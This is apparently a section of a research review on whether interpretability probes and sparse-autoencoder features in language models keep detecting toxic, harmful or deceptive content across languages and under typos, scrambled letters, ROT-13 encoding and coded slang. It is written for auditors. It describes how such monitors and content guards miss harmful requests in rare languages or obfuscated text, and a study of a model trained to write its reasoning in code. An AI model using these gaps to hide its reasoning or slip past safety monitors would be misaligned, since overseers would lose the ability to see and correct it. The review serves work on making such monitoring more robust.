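The English classifier did well in Russian, which uses a different alphabet, so it can't have depended entirely on English words. But online comments in any language may contain English insults, emoji or rows of exclamation marks, which could have helped it. The lists of important features overlapped much less than might be expected from the scores. English and Russian had an overlap of 0.237, meaning they shared about 8 of their top 20 features, while English and Chinese shared about 2.

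German did much worse than Russian, which is odd because German is closer to English and uses the same alphabet. The datasets may differ in what they count as toxic or how openly the comments express it. A test with translated text supports this explanation. Translation should raise the scores if the language is the problem, but Gallifant and colleagues got 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese, almost exactly as before. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they describe the condition in more than one way and machine translation can soften an insult. It still suggests that the drop from 0.945 to 0.710 is not all due to features failing to respond to German.

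*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a simpler detector whose classifications are easier to trace to particular features. For each language, the researchers chose a few SAE features that fired much more often on toxic comments than on clean ones. They classified a comment as toxic if any of these features fired anywhere in it. In English, this gave an F1 score above 0.90 for two Qwen3 models. Flagging every comment would score 0.67, since half the comments were toxic.

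To test whether the features responded to particular words or to toxicity more generally, the researchers applied the features chosen in English to 12 other languages. The features worked well in many of them, and better in the larger model. When the researchers chose features separately for each language, the lists overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. The evidence is therefore mixed, as the researchers conclude. The greater overlap in middle layers is a reason for an auditor to prefer them, and Karne's study also found the highest overlap there. However, detection in English worked best in middle-to-late layers, so the layer that works best for one language may not be the best choice across many.

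### Harmful requests in less common languages

Features for harm can seem to differ between languages because of how researchers label the examples. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) translated questions about hazardous technology from English into seven languages and gave them to three models. For each language and layer, they picked the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful answer. English shared the fewest of these features with other languages. In the late layers of Llama 3.1, its average overlap with any other language was at most 0.033. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1 in 9, or 0.11, so English shared no top feature with any given language in most of these layers.

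This doesn't show that the model understands harmful content differently in English, because the labels depended on how the model answered. Models refuse harmful requests less often in some languages than in others, so the same question could be labeled harmful in Hindi, where the model answered it, and harmless in English, where it refused. The features are then used to predict a different set of questions in each language, and there is little reason to expect the same five features in both. Labels based on the question itself would give a fairer comparison.

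Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used labels of this kind. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl. Three models refused an average of 88 per cent of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, but only 44 per cent in the six least common, which include Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The models might have failed to detect the harm in these languages, or detected it but still not refused.

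Aziz and colleagues built a direction for harm from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages. They used this direction, unchanged, to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85, even in many cases where the model refused few harmful requests. The models evidently still contained information that distinguished the two groups.

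However, harmful requests in the least common languages scored lower. As with keyword removal, AUROC can stay high after such a shift even if an alarm with a fixed threshold misses most of the harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues found that a threshold from the common languages often worked badly, especially for Qwen and Llama, and that one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved it considerably. Adjusting the threshold this way takes much less work than training a new probe. Karne's SAE features also have fixed thresholds, so some of their misses in Serbian could have the same cause.

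A high AUROC in Swahili or Khmer could reflect topic or sentence form rather than harm, because the test requests were translations, which preserve the differences in both between the harmful and harmless collections. Tests on other collections gave mixed results. The best classifier for Gemma, built on the same principle, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests) of 93 per cent on one benchmark and 90 per cent on another. A similar classifier for Llama, with a single calibration example, reached only 77 and 71 per cent.

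An auditor should also avoid using a refusal direction in place of a harm direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that languages covered by safety training share a refusal direction. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tests Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and reports that transfer depends on how well safety training covers the language the direction was taken from. In a language where the model seldom refuses, a refusal detector would miss many harmful requests that could still be identified as harmful from the activations.

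### Averaging over languages

Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's activations over several languages to separate it from any one of them. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole collection of texts that exists in every language. Let $v_\ell$ be the average activation in one layer over all the texts in language $\ell$, and let $L$ be the set of languages. Then

$$c = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} v_\ell, \qquad r_\ell = v_\ell - c$$

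where $c$ stands for the content that the translations share and $r_\ell$ for whatever is particular to the language. The method uses $r_\ell$ to make a model write in a chosen language, but an auditor could try subtracting it from the activations of, say, Swahili text before applying a probe trained on English. This would correct a shift that affects all Swahili texts equally. It would be only a partial correction if harmful requests shift more than harmless ones.

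O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the activations of SAE features from Gemma 2 2B across languages. The texts described concepts such as "author" and "paper" from several databases about academic conferences, and experts had already recorded which concepts in different databases match. The researchers machine-translated each description into French and Chinese, kept only the features that fired on both the English text and its translation, averaged their activations, and compared every pair of concepts.

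If the remaining features represent meaning better, matching concepts should now look more similar. The table shows how strongly similarity correlates with a true match.

| Descriptions | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The correlation rose in all four cases, though only slightly for long descriptions in French. But the paper didn't compare this with using two English versions of the same description. Keeping only the features that fire on both versions would remove a lot of noise even without a second language, so the gain may have little to do with translation. Matching concepts can also have the same name in two databases, as "author" does, and the paper doesn't report how well simply comparing words would have done.

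The features that survived averaging are another reason for caution. For one description of "author", three of about a dozen features remained. Their labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which has an obvious connection with authors. The labels may be wrong, but averaging preserves anything that stays the same in translation, including numbers, symbols and layout, so features that respond to these would also remain.

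Karne's results also suggest that two languages are too few. The features in that study had already fired in both English and Russian, the same requirement O'Reilly and colleagues used with English and French. At layer 53, they still failed to fire on almost a third of the Serbian versions. Adding more languages would remove more of the features that depend on particular words. It would also remove features that track the concept but respond too weakly in a rare language to pass their threshold, so an auditor should adjust the thresholds for each language before discarding any features.

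## Do features recognise misspelled, scrambled or encoded text?

Unlike translation, which replaces words with other correctly spelled words, obfuscation alters the words themselves through typos, scrambled letters or simple codes. This changes how the text is split into tokens. In Llama 3, "relationship" is a single token, so the model starts from a vector it has learned for that word. "Relatinioshp" isn't in the vocabulary, so the model receives several fragments instead. Capitalisation can also change the split. Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, according to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024).

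The model has to rebuild the word from these fragments before a feature for its meaning can respond. If it can't, the lack of response isn't evidence about the feature. A response is also limited evidence, because once the model has rebuilt "coffee" from a misspelling, a feature for the word "coffee" can respond as easily as a feature for the drink. Obfuscation can therefore show that a feature depends on a particular token, but it can't distinguish a feature for a word from one for its meaning.

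### How models rebuild words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally represents as one token and split them at random, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the activation at the last piece, where the model first has the whole word, with the starting vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest vector was the original word's more than 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 40 per cent when they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter instead.

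If a match at any layer counts, the figures rise to 93 per cent for split words and 66 per cent for typos, though this gives every word 32 chances to match. However, the test is strict, because an activation closest to "cat" counts as a failure for "cats".

Rare words have no single token to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the activation of each word's last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model could not repeat 23 per cent of these words, whichever layer the activation came from. Some correctly spelled words may therefore be hard for the model to recognise, as misspelled ones are.

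Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out how models rebuild words from fragments. In Llama 2 7B, most of the rebuilding happens in the second layer, where attention brings information from the first fragment to the last and the MLP combines the two. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Across thousands of such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the well-rebuilt word into the badly rebuilt one moved the result 53 per cent of the way towards the well-rebuilt word. All twelve models in the study used the same two steps, usually within the first third of their layers.

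How a word is split can matter more than how much of it stays intact. After "ad" plus "vanced", Llama 2 predicts a word such as "technology", much as it does after "advanced". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe on early activations to predict whether the model would rebuild a word successfully. Its AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. The test included only the best and worst fifths of the words, which makes the task easier. All the words were correctly spelled, so the probe would need testing on real typos before an auditor could use it to check whether the model has recognised a word.

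### Scrambled letters

In *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the damage is more severe. The researchers took words of at least ten letters, kept the first and last letters in place and scrambled between a quarter and all of the letters in between. They then compared the activation for the original word, $x_\ell$, with the activation for the last fragment of the scrambled word, $x'_\ell$, at each layer $\ell$:

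$$S_\ell = \frac{x_\ell \cdot x'_\ell}{\lVert x_\ell \rVert \, \lVert x'_\ell \rVert}$$

This score is the cosine similarity of the two activations. In three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, it started near zero and rose in later layers. Wei and colleagues call the final score nearly perfect for mildly scrambled words and report 0.5 for fully scrambled ones. But they also put the gap at 30 per cent, which would make the score for mild scrambling only about 0.7 or 0.8.

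A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has recovered half the meaning. On a similar measure in Busigin and Pinter's study, a badly rebuilt word scored about 0.43 against a different word that shared one of its fragments. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but it suggests that the model may barely recognise a fully scrambled word, so an auditor shouldn't expect a feature for the word's meaning to fire.

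Replacing the surrounding words with underscores hardly changed the scores. Wei and colleagues conclude that models depend mainly on a word's form, while human readers also use context when the form is unclear. But they measured the activation on the scrambled word itself, which can't reflect anything later in the sentence. The model may still recognise the word a few tokens later, so tests should measure activations there too.

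### Features that respond to the damage

Misspellings can also activate features that would otherwise be inactive. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simple stories without typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more SAE features were active in one layer than with clean text.

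Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious concepts", but counting them doesn't show what they represent. Some might be correctly responding to bad spelling. Either way, a harmless message full of typos could set off false alarms, so an auditor should test such messages as well as harmful ones.

The number of active features also rose with typos in Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on exam questions fell. The researchers link the two, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 7 percentage points when 5 per cent of the words had typos, and only another 6 when 75 per cent did. If the main cause were words lost to typos, most of the drop should have come later, so something else may have changed along with the first typos.

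A feature that fires on misspelled text could be responding to the error or just to the unusual fragments. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a way to separate these for attention heads, using clean text, text with typos, and correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens. If $s$ is a head's score on each kind of text, its specific response to typos is

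$$\Delta = s_{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_{\text{clean}},\, s_{\text{split}}\right)$$

An auditor could calculate the same difference for an SAE feature. A feature that responds only to fragments would score near zero, because it would fire just as strongly on the split text.

### Reading a letter-substitution code

Codes can remove every familiar word from a text. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still answered in ordinary English. It correctly answered 72 per cent of 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

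The researchers tried to recover the plain reasoning from the activations without using the code. They used the logit lens, a method that treats an activation from an intermediate layer as if it came from the last layer and finds the token it would produce. The output was mostly nonsense at layer 40 and best around layer 58 of 80, where one transcript included the words "figure out capital city state where US president". A second model turned the better transcripts into readable paragraphs, and a third rated many of these paragraphs as close to the original reasoning.

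Fang and Marks also built probes from plain names such as "Sally Ride". Activations were most similar to the probe where the coded name appeared in the reasoning, and the effect was strongest near layer 20. The probes could therefore detect the concept well before the layers where the logit lens worked. An auditor who tried only the logit lens at layer 40 might have wrongly concluded that the activations contained nothing readable.

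This is good evidence that a probe built on plain text can work on encoded text, but the conditions were favourable. The training data was English reasoning converted into the code, so the model could have learned to reason in English and encode each word near the end of its computation. The model was also writing the encoded text, which is easier than recognising a coded message from someone else. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerged during other kinds of training might not correspond so neatly to English.

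### Checking that the model understands

A test on altered text needs a separate measure of whether the model understood it. The four possible outcomes are:

| Does the model understand the altered text? | Does the feature respond? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature survives this alteration |
| Yes | No | The feature has failed |
| No | No | The test says nothing about the feature |
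| No | Yes | The feature responds to something else, such as a surviving fragment or the alteration itself |

The overall response rate can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a deception feature fires on 90 of 100 lies in plain text and on 54 of the same lies after scrambling, and the model understands 60 of the scrambled versions. If all 54 responses are to lies the model understood, the feature fires on 90 per cent of those, the same rate as in plain text. If only 27 are, it fires on 45 per cent of the lies the model understood and 68 per cent of those it didn't, so it is probably responding to something other than the deception.

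The simplest way to check whether a model understands altered text is to ask it to restate the text in plain words, but the result can be misleading. The model might decode the text letter by letter while writing its answer, even though the meaning was absent from the activations the feature reads. It might also refuse to restate a harmful text that it understood. Asking a question about the content that can be answered in one word mostly avoids the first problem, and using harmless texts altered in the same way avoids the second.

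In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how much difference such checks make. They studied two content guards, models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. When a guard passes a harmful encoded prompt, it may have failed to recognise the content, or recognised it and still classified it as safe. To tell these cases apart, they trained a probe on harmful and harmless prompts in plain text and applied it unchanged to 19 encoded versions.

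An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe could detect harmful content in 17 of the encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. But harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and controlling for this reduced the counts to 6 and 7. The researchers then counted an encoding only if the probe did clearly better on it than on encodings that the guard's base model (the general model it was built from) could never decode. This left 4 for each guard.

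In the first analysis, the most striking result was that one guard seemed to represent the content of a coded text while blocking none of it. That result didn't hold up, because the guard's base model couldn't decode the code at all. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as unmeasured, since a guard may recognise a text even when a probe finds nothing reliable. The base model is also an imperfect substitute for the guard, which can't be asked to restate a prompt because its format is fixed.

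The probe could also succeed by recognising an encoded version of a prompt from its training data. For one encoding, one guard seemed to recognise but not block 17 of 100 harmful prompts, and the other 23. When the researchers tested the probe only on prompts outside its training data, the figures fell to 8 and 7. The guards almost never blocked a prompt whose content the probe couldn't detect, so there was little sign that they were reacting to the encoding itself.

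### A probe that fails on readable typos

Ordinary typing errors are a clearer case of a detector failing on text that the model understands. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, then added an average of 3.3 small typing errors to each test prompt. A language model judged that the user's intent survived in 94.6 per cent of the pairs it compared, and the models' responses to prompts with so few errors mostly stayed equivalent.

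At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, the probe's miss rate rose from 2.6 to 14.6 per cent, but its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Prompts that lost their intent could explain the whole increase in misses only if they were concentrated among the malicious prompts.

Typos seem to reduce detection because of where the probe reads the activation. A typo changed the direction of the activation at the damaged token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15 per cent of that change remained about ten tokens later. When the researchers added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activation there, detection recovered to within 0.6 percentage points of its original level, so the information was still available.

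Typos were also a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the AUROC of five kinds of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 on text with no added errors.

### Euphemism and coded slang

Euphemisms use correctly spelled words, so the model has no spelling to reconstruct. "The company let her go" means that she lost her job, while "the climber let go" does not. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a classification of coded language, defines a euphemism as a softer or less explicit substitute for a direct expression. It lists euphemism separately from changes of script and from deliberate vagueness, where the audience has to infer the meaning from context. Euphemism tests whether a feature tracks meaning better than misspelled, scrambled or encoded text does, because nothing obvious would make a feature for the word "dismissed" fire on "let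 her go".

Slang needs the comprehension check even more than typos do, since a model can't work out a new code word from its spelling. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, gave seven language models coded versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19. They tested understanding by asking the models to recover the original words, and detection by asking whether each statement was misinformation. At some levels of alteration with code words, GPT-4o mini still flagged most of the statements but usually failed to recover the original words, presumably because the rest of the sentence revealed the topic. The test of understanding was strict, though, because a model can know what a code word means without producing the exact word it replaced.

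Those tests used the models' answers, and few published studies test probes or SAE features on euphemism and slang. The closest evidence comes from *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026), which used social media posts to train probes in four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97 on a collection of posts with plainer language, but only 0.70 to 0.82 on one with more figurative language.

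The errors on the second collection are consistent with a detector that depends partly on vocabulary. Most misses were figurative posts, posts about legal cases or news, or references to popular culture. Most false alarms were posts that used the vocabulary without expressing the writer's own distress, such as those from mental health campaigners. But the two collections also differ in how people labelled them, and small models may not understand every metaphor. Asking each model what the missed posts meant would show how many misses came from the probe rather than from the model misunderstanding the post.
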